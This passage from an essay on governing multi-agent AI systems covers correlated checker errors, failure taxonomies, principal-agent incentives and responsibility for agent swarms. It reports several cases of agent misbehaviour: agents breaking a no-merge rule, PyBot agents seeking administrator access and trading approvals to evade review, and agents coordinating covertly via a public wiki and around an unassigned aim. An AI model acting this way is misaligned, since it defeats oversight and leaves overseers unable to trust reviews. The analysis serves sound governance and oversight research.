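A checker also catches fewer errors when it makes the same mistakes as the agent it checks. Suppose that head office in the garage example works out each part again and compares the answers, and that when a branch is wrong, head office is wrong too half the time. If their answers match in a third of the cases where both are wrong, one branch error in six escapes and the garage fails 4.1 per cent of the time. The failure rate rises to 7.3 per cent if they match in 60 per cent of those cases, and to 11.9 per cent if they always match.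 Kim, Garg and colleagues found the same weakness when they used one model's answers to mark another's. This method marked shared errors as correct, and so overrated models less accurate than the marker.

Someone choosing a checker therefore needs to know how often two models fail together and how often their wrong answers match. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines the two by measuring how often both models give the same wrong answer among the cases where at least one is wrong. Suppose two models answer 100 questions. On 20 of them only one model is wrong, and on another 20 both are wrong, 12 times with the same answer. The earlier measure counts only the 20 questions both got wrong and gives 12/20, or 60 per cent, while the combined measure counts all 40 and gives 12/40, or 30 per cent.

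Newer tests have found even stronger agreement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, which the paper takes as a sign that the group in some sense knew the answers. That seems too generous, because if each question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7 per cent of the time.

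Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The paper contrasts this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found typical of human forecasters. The contrast is probably exaggerated. When an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, so their errors are correlated even if they reasoned separately. A fair comparison would need people and models to answer the same questions.

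Discussion before a vote can make the agents' errors more alike. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents criticised each other's estimates and the group abandoned a correct minority view. In another case, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found real evidence. These single cases show that such failures happen, but not how often. A simple precaution is to record each agent's answer before it reads the others'.

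### A classification of failures

False claims and shared misjudgements are only some of the ways a team can fail. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) used records of teams at work to investigate what goes wrong. Six experts studied 150 records, averaging over 15,000 lines each, from five systems. They started without a list of failures, labelled the problems they saw, and compared the labels across systems, continuing until they found no new kinds of problem in new records.

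Three of the experts then labelled small sets of records separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. After three rounds, their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The final list had 14 kinds of failure in three categories. OpenAI's o1 language model used the list to label 1,642 records from seven systems.

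| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%); not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%); ignoring the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Withholding information; not asking for clarification; ignoring another agent's input |
| Task verification | 23.5% | Stopping too early; checking the result badly or not at all |

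The shares add up to 100 per cent, so they are percentages of the failures found, not of all tasks. The proportion of tasks that failed ranged from 41 to 86.7 per cent across the seven systems.

In one example of misalignment, an agent that operated a telephone app knew the required username format but didn't tell its supervisor. The supervisor didn't ask, the login failed repeatedly, and the task failed. No agent had made a false claim, so a filter for false claims would not have caught the error.

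Another system, ChatDev, imitates a software company. The agent acting as chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion without the chief executive's agreement. Giving the chief executive the final decision contributed to a 9.4 per cent rise in the success rate. Cemri and colleagues use such cases to argue that many failures come from the team's design and not only from the underlying model, though they also found that small repairs often weren't enough.

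The exact shares deserve less confidence than the list of failures. Three of the seven systems supplied more than three quarters of the records, and the models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old. In a test against human labels, o1 missed 23 per cent of the failures that people had marked, and about 17 per cent of the failures it reported were ones people had not marked. People also find it hard to tell similar failures apart. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) develops a different classification, and its initial agreement was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because the boundaries between similar kinds of failure were unclear. The experts in the earlier study reached high agreement after discussing such boundaries at length.

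The classification also reflects teams that share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents with different principals and private information, as when the merchant's purchasing agent deals with a brickmaker's sales agent. Its classification has no counterpart to repeating steps, the largest single item in the design category. What counts as a failure can also change. Sharing information freely would be good teamwork inside one firm, but if the purchasing agent reveals the highest price the merchant would pay, it has failed its own principal.

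## Setting limits on what a local agent may do

A purchasing agent that reveals the highest price the merchant would pay has made a mistake, but agents can also misuse their discretion while understanding the job. If a branch manager gives his brother-in-law the ten per cent discount meant for good customers, he stays within his limit and the till records nothing unusual.

Head office can send a manager a memo saying that discounts are for regular trade customers. This is an instruction, which he may or may not follow. Head office can also program the till to refuse a discount to anyone who has spent less than £5,000 this year. This is an enforced limit, a restriction that the surrounding system imposes whatever the agent decides. Head office still has to rely partly on the manager's honesty, because the till would allow him to give his brother-in-law an unjustified discount if the brother-in-law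 had spent £5,000.

### How front-line staff remake policy

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that public employees who deal directly with citizens, such as teachers, police officers and social workers, in effect make policy, because what a citizen receives depends on their decisions. A law may promise help to every eligible family, but a social worker with twice as many families as she can visit has to choose among them.

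Lipsky blamed working conditions rather than bad character. Front-line staff have too little time and money to meet demand, their goals are vague or conflicting, and their managers can't easily measure good work. They cope by developing routines, such as making people wait, not mentioning some services, or favouring the cases most likely to succeed. When most of a town's social workers do this, their routines become the town's policy in practice.

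Adding rules doesn't necessarily reduce this discretion. Police officers have more laws than they can enforce, so a longer list may leave them with more choice. Lipsky also thought that front-line staff needed some discretion, because people's circumstances vary too much for any set of rules to cover.

An AI worker is in a similar position when its task needs more tokens than it is allowed. Suppose the worker assigned to the seventh town has to check prices at forty suppliers but has only enough tokens to check fifteen. It may pick the fifteen with the clearest websites, which are probably the larger firms, and present their prices as the town's. If all twelve workers run the same model, they may all take this shortcut, and the report on the building trade would then cover only large suppliers.

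AI agents also break rules when they have enough resources to follow them. *Only the Human Merges* (Grazier, 2026) describes a software project in which AI agents wrote most of the changes. In August, Grazier told them to write no comments, the notes that programmers leave in code for human readers. Seven weeks later, the code contained about 1,200 new ones. The models had probably learned to write comments from code that was full of them. Overwork is an unlikely explanation, since leaving out a comment takes no effort.

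The project had another written rule, that agents must never merge a change into the shared code. On 24 September an agent merged one. Four days later Grazier replaced the rule with a permission setting on the server that blocks agents from merging, and by mid-November, when he wrote, no agent had merged anything since. One breach is too few to show how often the written rule would have failed. But the server setting works however the agents behave, as long as none of them gains access to an account with wider permissions.

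Grazier concludes that rules about who makes each decision should be strictly enforced, and that agents can manage with fewer instructions about how to work. His own example suggests a slightly different dividing line, which is whether software can detect a violation. A server could reject every change that contains a comment as easily as it refuses a merge. It can't recognise a badly chosen source or a misleading description of a town, so rules about these have to remain instructions.

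### Effort that follows the measure

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained what happens when a principal can measure only part of a job. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores has reason to spend more time on the tested skills and less on promoting curiosity or creative thinking.

A simple version of their model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that a branch manager spends t₁ hours a week on selling and t₂ hours on keeping the yard safe. Head office can measure his sales but not the state of the yard, so it pays him a bonus worth α for each hour he spends selling. His gain is

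αt₁ − c(t₁ + t₂)

where c is the burden of his total hours. Without a bonus, he is willing to work 40 hours and doesn't mind how he divides them, so he follows head office's request to spend half on each job. With a bonus, moving an hour from the yard to selling earns him α and costs him nothing. However small α is, he moves all his hours.

Suppose that the bonus also persuades him to work 50 hours, and that the value of his work to the firm is

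10√t₁ + 10√t₂

so that each extra hour on a job is worth less than the one before. The value falls from 89 to 71, although he works 25 per cent longer.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that it can be best to pay no bonus when an important part of the job is hard to measure. A firm can also split the job, so that one person sells on commission and another looks after the yard for a fixed wage. Or it can forbid activities that compete for the employee's time, such as private work during office hours. Such restrictions substitute for rewards when performance is hard to measure, which makes them useful for unpaid AI workers.

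An AI agent's closest equivalent to a bonus is its training score, or a test that decides whether a system accepts its work. If the worker on the seventh town must give a source for every price, it can pass by leaving out suppliers whose prices are hard to find. Cursor's coding agents preferred small, safe changes, which fits this pattern, though nobody established why. Carlini gave one agent the job of merging duplicate code, which resembles the remedy of separating the jobs, because passing more tests would never have required merging that code.

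A recent experiment in automated research shows a similar imbalance. According to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), an article from the Russian technology outlet iXBT, nearly 1,000 AI agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies in twelve weeks. Two AI judges compared 202 of the studies with recent papers by people, without knowing which the agents had written.

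| Average score out of 10 | AI agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Conclusions match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents did best on the qualities that are easiest for a reviewer to check, and they often chose familiar topics or small variations on existing tests. This is consistent with the agents focusing on what was being measured. But agents that lacked good ideas would have produced the same scores, and the AI judges may have favoured the kind of care that AI agents take.

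The remedies also work differently for people and AI agents. If head office ends the sales bonus, the manager has a reason to return to the yard next week. But removing a test from an AI agent's task may not change a habit the model learned in training.

### Supervisors who protect the people they supervise

Organisations often appoint a supervisor to watch what they can't measure. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) analyses what happens when the supervisor and the supervised agent cooperate against the principal. In his model, the supervisor sometimes finds evidence about the agent, which the supervisor can hide but can't forge. The agent may offer the supervisor something to hide it.

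For example, suppose an inspector finds that stock is missing from a branch. If head office learns of it, the manager loses a bonus of Δ. He would therefore give up anything worth less than Δ to keep the inspector quiet. Let k be the share of this value that the inspector actually gets. It is 1 if the manager can pay in cash without risk, and lower if he has to offer awkward favours. To make honesty worthwhile, head office must pay the inspector a reward s for each shortage reported, with

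s ≥ kΔ

If the manager's bonus is £1,000 and k is 0.5, the reward has to be at least £500. Head office can lower this minimum by reducing the manager's bonus, so the risk of collusion is a reason to offer weaker incentives. Head office can also make favours harder to return, for example by sending a different inspector each year.

The arrangement is weakest when managers inspect each other. The North manager can approve East's stock count, and the East manager can approve North's. Each has exactly what the other wants, so k is close to 1. Both also avoid the work of counting the bricks.

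AI agents that review each other's work can approve everything without finding any errors, whereas Tirole's supervisor finds something and hides it. The reviewer may run the same model as the author and fail to see the error, or training may have made it too agreeable. Rewarding honest reports would not help in that case, because the reviewer has nothing to report. The system needs evidence that a review took place.

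### PyBot: approval without review

From 5 to 13 November 2026, Hugging Face ran PyBot, an experiment in which AI agents proposed, approved and merged changes to shared code. Patiño, Tunstall, Burtenshaw and von Werra reported on it on 25 November. The agents exchanged about 175,000 messages and merged more than 8,500 changes, or about 20 messages per change. At an even pace over nine full days, that is one merged change roughly every 90 seconds. A person who spent ten minutes reading each change would have needed about 1,400 hours.

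The experiment relied on rules instead. A change needed approval before it could enter the shared code, and it had to pass through a queue. The rules also limited the number of open requests, which are proposed changes that nobody has yet merged or closed.

A cap matters because a waiting change goes out of date. If the numbers are steady, the average wait is

open requests ÷ requests closed per hour

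At PyBot's average of about 39 merges an hour, a request would wait about ten hours if 400 were open and about one hour if 40 were, ignoring requests that agents closed without merging. During a ten-hour wait, other agents would merge several hundred changes, some of them perhaps to the same functions.

A merge queue adds changes to a codebase in turn, normally after automatically testing each one against the latest version. This catches changes that work separately but fail together. The queue can also become a bottleneck, as Danjou's *Steve Yegge Deleted the Wrong Thing* explains using another project. The programmer Steve Yegge ran about forty agents that wrote 175 to 250 changes a day, while a full build and test of his game took half an hour. Only 48 builds can run one after another in a day, so he tested changes in batches of ten.

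Batches help less than one might expect. If each change has a 5 per cent chance of breaking the build, a batch of ten fails about 40 per cent of the time, and finding a single faulty change by repeatedly halving the batch takes between three and four more builds. Each batch therefore takes about 2.4 builds on average, so the queue can handle about 200 changes a day, fewer than the agents wrote on busy days. Yegge's queue grew to 166 changes. He then abandoned the queue, merged well over a hundred changes at once and sent agents to repair the damage. Danjou, who sells merge queues and acknowledges his commercial interest, accepts the arithmetic but argues that the repairs become much harder once the agents that wrote the changes are gone.

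Some of PyBot's limits held better than others. An attempt to gain administrator access, which would have given control over the rules themselves, was refused. But agents got round the approval rule by exchanging approvals, so their changes had the required approval although nobody had really reviewed them.

Administrator access is a single permission that can be withheld from an agent. The approval rule was meant to make another agent examine the code, but it could only require a record of approval, which an agent can produce with almost no effort. Similarly, a firm that requires two signatures on every cheque can end up with a second signatory who signs without checking.

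Suppose agents propose 1,000 changes, of which 100 are faulty, and a real review catches 80 per cent of the faults. If every change gets a real review, 20 faulty changes get through. If agents instead trade approvals without review for half of the changes, 60 faulty changes get through. Every merged change has an approval in both cases, so counting approvals would not reveal the difference.

Holmström and Milgrom's model explains part of this, because the rule counted approvals but not reading. Tirole's model also applies, except that agents gain from an exchange even when there is no fault to hide. The cap may have added to the temptation. Once open requests reach the cap, an agent has to wait for one to close before it can make another, so a quick approval becomes more valuable. Testing this would require rerunning the experiment with a different cap.

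Human review isn't an ideal standard either. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports on a study by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of 25,264 requests by AI agents in public software projects. In 78.9 per cent of cases, a single developer reviewed the code, fixed it and merged it. The acceptance rate was nearly the same whether one person handled a request (81.2 per cent) or several did (80.3 per cent), though groups more often dealt with repairs and single reviewers with new features. The study didn't measure how many faults appeared later.

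A better rule would require something that is hard to produce without doing the review. In the automated research experiment, one laboratory founded a journal whose authors, editors and reviewers were all AI agents. The reviewers reran the submitted code on the original data and found errors that were not visible in the text. Software can check whether an agent ran the code, but not whether it thought about the result.

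Choosing reviewers at random would also make it harder for agents to trade approvals. If fifty agents take part, an agent whose change has just been approved has only about a 2 per cent chance of being chosen to review the approver's next change. This stops bargains between pairs, but not a general habit of approving everything. To detect that, the organisers could plant a known fault in one request in fifty and remove it before the merge. An agent that approved 100 requests without reading them would have an 87 per cent chance of approving at least one planted fault.

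### The DAO: rules that nobody could override

The agents in PyBot evaded the purpose of a rule. Rules can also cause harm when a system applies them exactly as written and nobody has the authority to intervene.

The DAO was an investment fund that began in April 2016 on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs as well as recording payments. Investors bought its tokens with ether, Ethereum's currency, and could then vote on which projects to fund. The fund had no directors, and its published terms gave the fund's code priority over any description of what the code did. It raised ether worth about $150 million.

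The code allowed investors to withdraw their share, but it sent the money before it reduced their balance. Imagine a clerk at the merchant's returns desk who pays £100 for a credit note before crossing it out. A customer who could present the note again in between would be paid twice. A human clerk would surely object, but The DAO's code had no instruction to reject the second request. On 17 June, an attacker's program requested another payment each time it received one, before the balance changed. It withdrew about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million.

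Everyone could see the withdrawals on the public blockchain, but nobody could stop them. Changing the fund's code required a vote that took at least two weeks. Someone claiming to be the attacker argued in an anonymous letter that the withdrawals were legitimate because the code permitted them, and The DAO's own terms made this argument difficult to answer.

The ether had gone into a separate fund, and one of the original fund's rules happened to give people time by keeping it there for about four weeks. Meanwhile, volunteers used the same flaw to move much of the remaining ether to safety. Ethereum's developers then proposed changing the blockchain itself. In an informal poll that weighted votes by the amount of ether held, about 87 per cent of the vote supported this, but the voters held only a small part of all the ether in existence.

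On 20 July, most of the people who ran the network's computers switched to software that moved the ether to a new program, where The DAO's investors could reclaim it. A minority thought this broke the promise that nobody could alter the blockchain. They kept running the old version, which became a separate currency called Ethereum Classic.

The DAO's designers had tried to remove discretion, but people outside it ended up exercising it, much as informal leaders appear in groups that reject formal ones. There were no rules for who could reverse a payment, what majority they needed or what kind of loss justified it. Most people would probably prefer this outcome to letting the attacker keep the money. But it was possible only because the fund was large enough for people across the whole network to care, and a small investor who lost ether through a similar flaw would be unlikely to get the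 same help.

An organisation can instead decide in advance who may override its rules, and keep that power narrow. For example, the merchant could let a duty manager stop all refunds for a day but not issue any. A duty manager who misused this power could delay customers' refunds but not take the money. Many later blockchain programs have a pause function for the same reason, though whoever controls it can still do harm by using it at the wrong moment.

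Rules can also handle routine cases and leave the rest to people. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) describes GreenLight, which lets an AI reviewer approve changes by the maintainers of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. It is modelled on a system at Meta that merges low-risk changes automatically after safety checks, a risk score and a review by a language model. This works like the ceiling on a branch manager's orders, except that the limit is on risk rather than the number of pallets.

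This division makes human review feasible even at PyBot's pace. If 5 per cent of about 940 changes a day went to a person who spent ten minutes on each, the reviews would take just under eight hours. The protection then depends heavily on the risk score, and a small but dangerous change can easily look harmless. The DAO's flaw, for example, lay largely in the order of two operations.

### When every agent stays within its limits

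A group of agents can exceed a shared limit even when each agent keeps to its own. Suppose the price database can handle 100 queries a minute and each of the twelve workers may send 10. If all of them use their full allowance, they send 120 and the database slows down.

In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) examine risks of this kind for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. "Governed" means that one organisation controls how all the agents are set up and used. They argue that even then, agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. The table gives their six failure modes with examples from the report on twelve towns.

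| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | One agent's erratic performance spreads and grows | A worker misreads a price list, and the others build on its figures |
| Communication failures | Agents misunderstand each other, lose information or talk in circles | A price per pallet becomes a price per brick in a handover |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models fail on the same input | All twelve workers misread the same date format |
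| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently | A worker drops a correct figure because the others disagree |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent makes wrong assumptions about what others know, want or will do | A worker doesn't mention a closed road because it assumes the orchestrator knows |
| Mixed motive dynamics | Each agent pursues a sensible aim of its own and the group does worse | Every worker uses its full allowance of queries and the database slows down |

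PyBot's exchanged approvals fit the last of these best, since each agent got its change through sooner and the shared code received less scrutiny. The database also needs a limit on the group, such as a total of 100 queries a minute shared by the workers. Permissions for individual agents do little about monoculture or conformity, because an agent doesn't need access to anything to agree with a wrong answer.

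Reid and colleagues concentrate on unreliable agents rather than deceptive ones. In July 2025 they judged that most of the risk to organisations came from agents that were not capable enough, though they also advised readers to follow research on deception. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents that should have worked separately organised themselves around an aim nobody had assigned.

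Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, with more exposure to real consequences at each stage, to find such problems before they do much harm. They warn that tests before deployment have fundamental limits, and recommend comparing several kinds of evidence, including simulations, records of real use and deliberate attempts to make the system fail. At the builders' merchant, the purchasing agents might practise on last year's orders, then suggest orders for a person to place, and later place orders up to £200 themselves. They would have to be tested as a group, because twelve agents can each order sensibly and still fill every yard with the same bricks.

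## Who answers for what a group of agents does

If twelve AI purchasing agents at a builders' merchant each order sensibly but together fill every yard with the same bricks, the firm loses money although no agent broke a rule. If branch managers had placed the orders, the owners could question the head of purchasing, whose job includes watching the total, and check the order books to see who approved what. A brickmaker with an unpaid invoice could sue the company, which is a legal person, without working out which manager was at fault. Designers of AI systems have copied the practices of naming who is responsible and recording approvals, but a group of AI agents has no equivalent of the company as a legal person that can be sued.

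### One accountable owner

Many firms use a RACI chart to record who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task. The responsible people do the work, and the accountable person answers for the result. Several people can be responsible, but by convention only one is accountable. If the heads of purchasing and sales both answered for the total stock, each could expect the other to watch it.

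Chen and colleagues built this convention into their software for teams of AI agents. If ρ(r) is the label of role r, the software checks when it loads a team that

|{r : ρ(r) = A}| ≤ 1

At most one role may have the label "accountable". This rule is weaker than the firms' convention, because a team with no accountable role also satisfies it. Each role also keeps the same label for all of the team's tasks, whereas a firm's chart can name a different owner for each task. The experiments showed that the label affects the result only if the work passes through the accountable agent.

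Giving an AI agent a title such as "head of purchasing" can help an engineer find whose output to inspect, but a person or a company still has to bear the consequences of the agent's decisions. A human head of purchasing can explain her decision and lose her job over it. The agent has no job to lose, and it may not remember the decision once its session ends.

### What sub-delegation does to the rule

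The single-owner rule is easiest to apply inside one team. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling transactions between AI agents, describes a logistics agent that has to book freight space below a maximum fee. The logistics agent asks a broker agent to find the space, and the broker asks a carrier agent to make the booking.

Suppose the maximum is £500 and the booking costs £620. The company selling the space delivered what it had agreed, so the customer has no claim against it. The logistics agent may not have mentioned the maximum, the broker may have left it out of its own request, or the carrier agent may have ignored it. If each of the three belongs to a separate team with one accountable agent, all three teams satisfy the rule, but any of the three accountable agents could still be responsible for the overcharge.

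*RAILS* addresses this by attaching a hash to each handover. The hash is a short code computed from the agreed terms, and it changes if anyone alters them. An investigator can follow the hashes to find the first handover where the £500 maximum is missing. Each agent also has a lasting record of its performance, including whom it chose to delegate to and on what terms. The broker therefore can't clear itself by pointing out that the carrier agent made the booking.

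Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, instead divides responsibility by formula. Let αⱼ be the share of decision authority that agent j receives from the agent before it, from 0 if it may only make recommendations to 1 if it acts without review. In a chain of k agents below the original principal, agent j's share of the responsibility is

wⱼ = α₁α₂…αⱼ(1 − αⱼ₊₁)

and the last agent's share is α₁α₂…αₖ. Suppose the logistics agent gives the broker 0.8 of the authority, and the broker gives the carrier agent half of what it received. The broker's share is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the carrier agent's is also 0.4.

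These shares add up to 0.8, although Sun states that they always add up to 1. The middle terms cancel, leaving α₁, so the total is 1 only if the principal hands over all its authority. The missing 0.2 belongs to the logistics agent, which the formula leaves out. Adding a share of 1 − α₁ for the principal brings the total to 1.

Even then, the formula would let a principal reduce its own share of responsibility by supervising less. If each of five agents in a chain receives 0.9 of the authority of the one before, the last agent has 59 per cent of the responsibility and the original principal only 10 per cent. In a firm, by contrast, a head office that gives a branch manager wide discretion usually still answers for that decision.

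Tomašev and colleagues propose liability firebreaks for long chains. At a firebreak, an agent must either accept responsibility for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. They want firebreaks to be stricter for irreversible actions, such as financial trades, than for drafts. In the freight example, the broker might reach a firebreak just before the booking. If it accepted responsibility, the customer would know whom to pursue, but could recover little unless the broker had a deposit, insurance or an owner who could pay.

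### How a group can decide what its members reject

Even perfect records don't always show who made a group's decision, because the decision may differ from what most of its members think. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use such cases to argue that some organised groups are agents in their own right.

Suppose three AI agents advise the builders' merchant on opening a branch in the seventh town. They agree that the merchant should open it only if demand is growing and a suitable site is available.

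| | Is demand growing? | Is there a site? | Open a branch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose three agents must decide whether to recommend opening a branch, and all agree that they should if there is enough demand and a suitable site, and not otherwise. One agent thinks both conditions are met, one thinks only demand is sufficient, and one thinks only the site is suitable. Each agent is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise while a majority rejects the conclusion, which is known as the discursive dilemma. If the group votes on the premises and draws the conclusion, it recommends a branch that two of its three members oppose. If it votes on the conclusion, it opposes the branch but can't justify this by its majority views about demand and sites.

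Suppose the merchant also needs to find a good manager, which adds a third premise, and each of the three agents doubts a different premise. Every premise then wins by two votes to one, so a group that votes on premises recommends a branch that all three agents think is a mistake.

Such cases needn't be rare. Suppose that demand is growing and there is a site, and that each agent judges each point correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently. The dilemma arises if one agent accepts both points and the other two each accept a different one, which has probability

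6 × 0.64 × 0.16 × 0.16

or 9.8 per cent. Voting on the premises then gives the right recommendation 80 per cent of the time, and voting on the conclusion only 70 per cent. If there is in fact no site, voting on the conclusion is slightly better, at 93 per cent against 91. The choice of voting rule therefore affects which mistakes the group makes, and in an AI system a designer usually makes that choice.

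List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Any procedure that accepts every consistent set of opinions and treats all members and all questions alike can leave the group with views that are inconsistent or incomplete. To act sensibly, a group has to make its views fit together, which sometimes means overruling its members on a particular question. They conclude that the group's views are in this sense its own, and their argument doesn't require the group to be conscious.

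On one view, a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options and controls which one it takes. Its members remain responsible for their own parts. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* applies this kind of view to the British state and its National Health Service, which gave patients contaminated blood products. Individual officials may deserve less blame than the wrong warrants, and on this view the institutions are themselves also to blame.

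### List on swarms of AI agents

In October 2026 List discussed AI swarms, meaning large groups of agents that work together, with Matija Franklin, one of the researchers behind Google DeepMind's delegation proposal. The conversation appears in Franklin and Rachman's *Q&A* (2026). List named three conditions for agency: a system must represent its environment, have goals, and be able to act on the environment to pursue those goals. A crowd moving through a public square doesn't meet these conditions, but a company can, and he argued that AI systems can too. In his view, organisations such as the Roman Catholic Church were the first artificial agents, and AI systems are a newer example.

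List is mainly concerned with the responsibility gap, where somebody suffers harm that nobody can trace to a particular person's action. When a company causes such harm, the company itself can be liable and pay compensation, even if no employee, manager or director is liable. He sees this as a template for AI.

List is unsure how much of the template applies to AI systems. A court can take a company's assets, but he asked what the equivalent sanction for an AI system would be. Deleting a swarm would stop it but wouldn't compensate anyone. When Franklin asked whether recent incidents were early signs of group agency, List called them scary for society and fascinating to study, then turned to the benefits of pooling judgements. In a study of multiple-choice exams, Nicholas Miller constructed an imaginary student who gave the most common answer in the class to each question. This student did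 much better than the real students' average. But performing well as a group isn't enough for group agency, since nobody would hold the imaginary student responsible for anything.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems seem to come closer to being a group agent. They kept shared notes, settled on an aim and acted on it. However, *Flag Game* (2026) notes that the few agents that expressed ethical hesitation rarely changed their behaviour as a result. An employee with similar doubts could take them to a compliance officer with the authority to stop the work. The agents had no such procedure for turning one member's doubt into a group decision. By List and Pettit's standard, it is therefore doubtful that the group could be held responsible, even if it were an agent. The safety researcher David Krueger, quoted in CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, suggests that a swarm may be better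 viewed as a single mind. That would settle whom to blame only if there were also a way to hold that mind to account.

In *Group agency and artificial intelligence* (2021), List tentatively argued that AI systems could be responsible agents under certain conditions. List recommended that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can act as moral agents or somebody has arranged to take over the liability. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability* (2022), Da Silva replied that requiring moral AI is too technically demanding and that there are other ways to check a system's quality. He also argued that a transfer of liability works only by relying on rules about group responsibility that need their own justification, so AI requires no special rules. Under both proposals, however, the person seeking compensation ends up dealing with people or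 an existing organisation.

### How much work people can check

Someone who answers for a group of agents needs some idea of what they are doing. Reviewing PyBot's 8,500 changes at ten minutes each would have taken one person about 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks. Hugging Face would have needed twenty reviewers working eight hours every day to keep up during the nine-day experiment. Reading the agents' 175,000 messages at ten seconds each would have taken another 486 hours, which would have required seven more people.

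Checking a random sample takes much less time. Suppose 1 per cent of the changes, or 85, were faulty. A sample of 300 would take 50 hours to check and would have a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one faulty change. On average it would contain three, so about 82 would go undetected. A supervisor could learn from this that the system needs attention, but couldn't vouch for any change outside the sample.

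Managers call the number of people one person can supervise the span of control. Tomašev and colleagues want to know the equivalent for AI agents, and expect it to depend on the task, with sensitive work needing closer and more expensive oversight. In the simplest case, if each agent makes r decisions an hour that need review, and each review takes t minutes, one person can supervise at most

60/(rt)

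agents. If every agent makes one such decision an hour and a review takes ten minutes, the limit is six. If software reliably picks out the 5 per cent of decisions that need a person, it rises to 120. The number of agents matters less here than how many of their decisions need human judgement.

### Outlawing large swarms

The management scholar Tom Davenport argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026) that agents need a person watching them, that one person can watch perhaps fewer than ten at a time, and that governments should outlaw large swarms. He draws on a Google DeepMind article that applies Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities govern shared resources. The article treats ease of monitoring as the most important condition for success. The DeepMind researchers hope that agents will monitor each other, but admit that nobody yet knows how to arrange this. PyBot's agents approved each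 other's changes without reviewing them, which gives some reason to share Davenport's doubts.

The case is strongest for what agents do between themselves. Ten agents can form 45 different pairs, and 1,200 can form 719,400. Twenty reviewers who carefully read every change, one at a time, could still miss an agreement between two agents.

A ban would also prevent useful work. Davenport himself says that OpenAI assigned roughly 10,000 agents to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and he accepts that they solved it. He adds that OpenAI couldn't rule out that the agents had used data from a researcher who was close to a solution.

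A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as a swarm. OpenAI intended the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident to work separately, so a rule about teams would have treated each agent as its own team. Agents can also find each other in places nobody set up for them. *Flag Game* reports that in May and June 2026 another group of OpenAI agents used a public German wiki as a message board. An effective law would have to count all the agents that could reach each other, which might include nearly every agent with internet access. Requiring operators to keep agents apart unless they have permission to communicate seems easier to enforce than a limit on numbers.

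### Changing the shared environment

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) call for more safety work on the conditions under which agents interact. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that carry on return with a full catch, so fewer boats turn back next time. Similarly, well-behaved AI agents may lose out to others that ignore the rules, so training each agent to behave well doesn't guarantee a well-behaved group. Bariach and Law still consider such training essential, but want equally serious investment in the incentives agents face.

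Enforcement works even on captains who don't care about whales. Suppose the catch is worth £2,000 and the fine is £10,000. A captain who cares only about money turns back if the chance of being caught is above 20 per cent. If a harbourmaster raises that chance to 25 per cent, all such captains will start turning back, whoever trained them. With AI agents, a marketplace operator might demand a deposit from each agent and keep it if that agent is proven to have broken the rules.

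Social Europe's *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* supports this change of focus by comparing AI regulation to banking regulation. Before the financial crisis, regulators examined individual banks and missed the risks between them. The European Union's AI Act likewise concentrates on individual models.

The main objection is that often nobody is in charge of a shared environment. Hugging Face could set the rules for PyBot because it owned the server, but nobody owns the whole internet, and a strict marketplace may lose business to a lax one. The proposal also doesn't fully settle who is responsible for harm. In a harbour, for example, if the harbourmaster was asleep, someone still has to decide whether he, the captains or the boats' owners should pay for the damage.

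### Making the deployer pay

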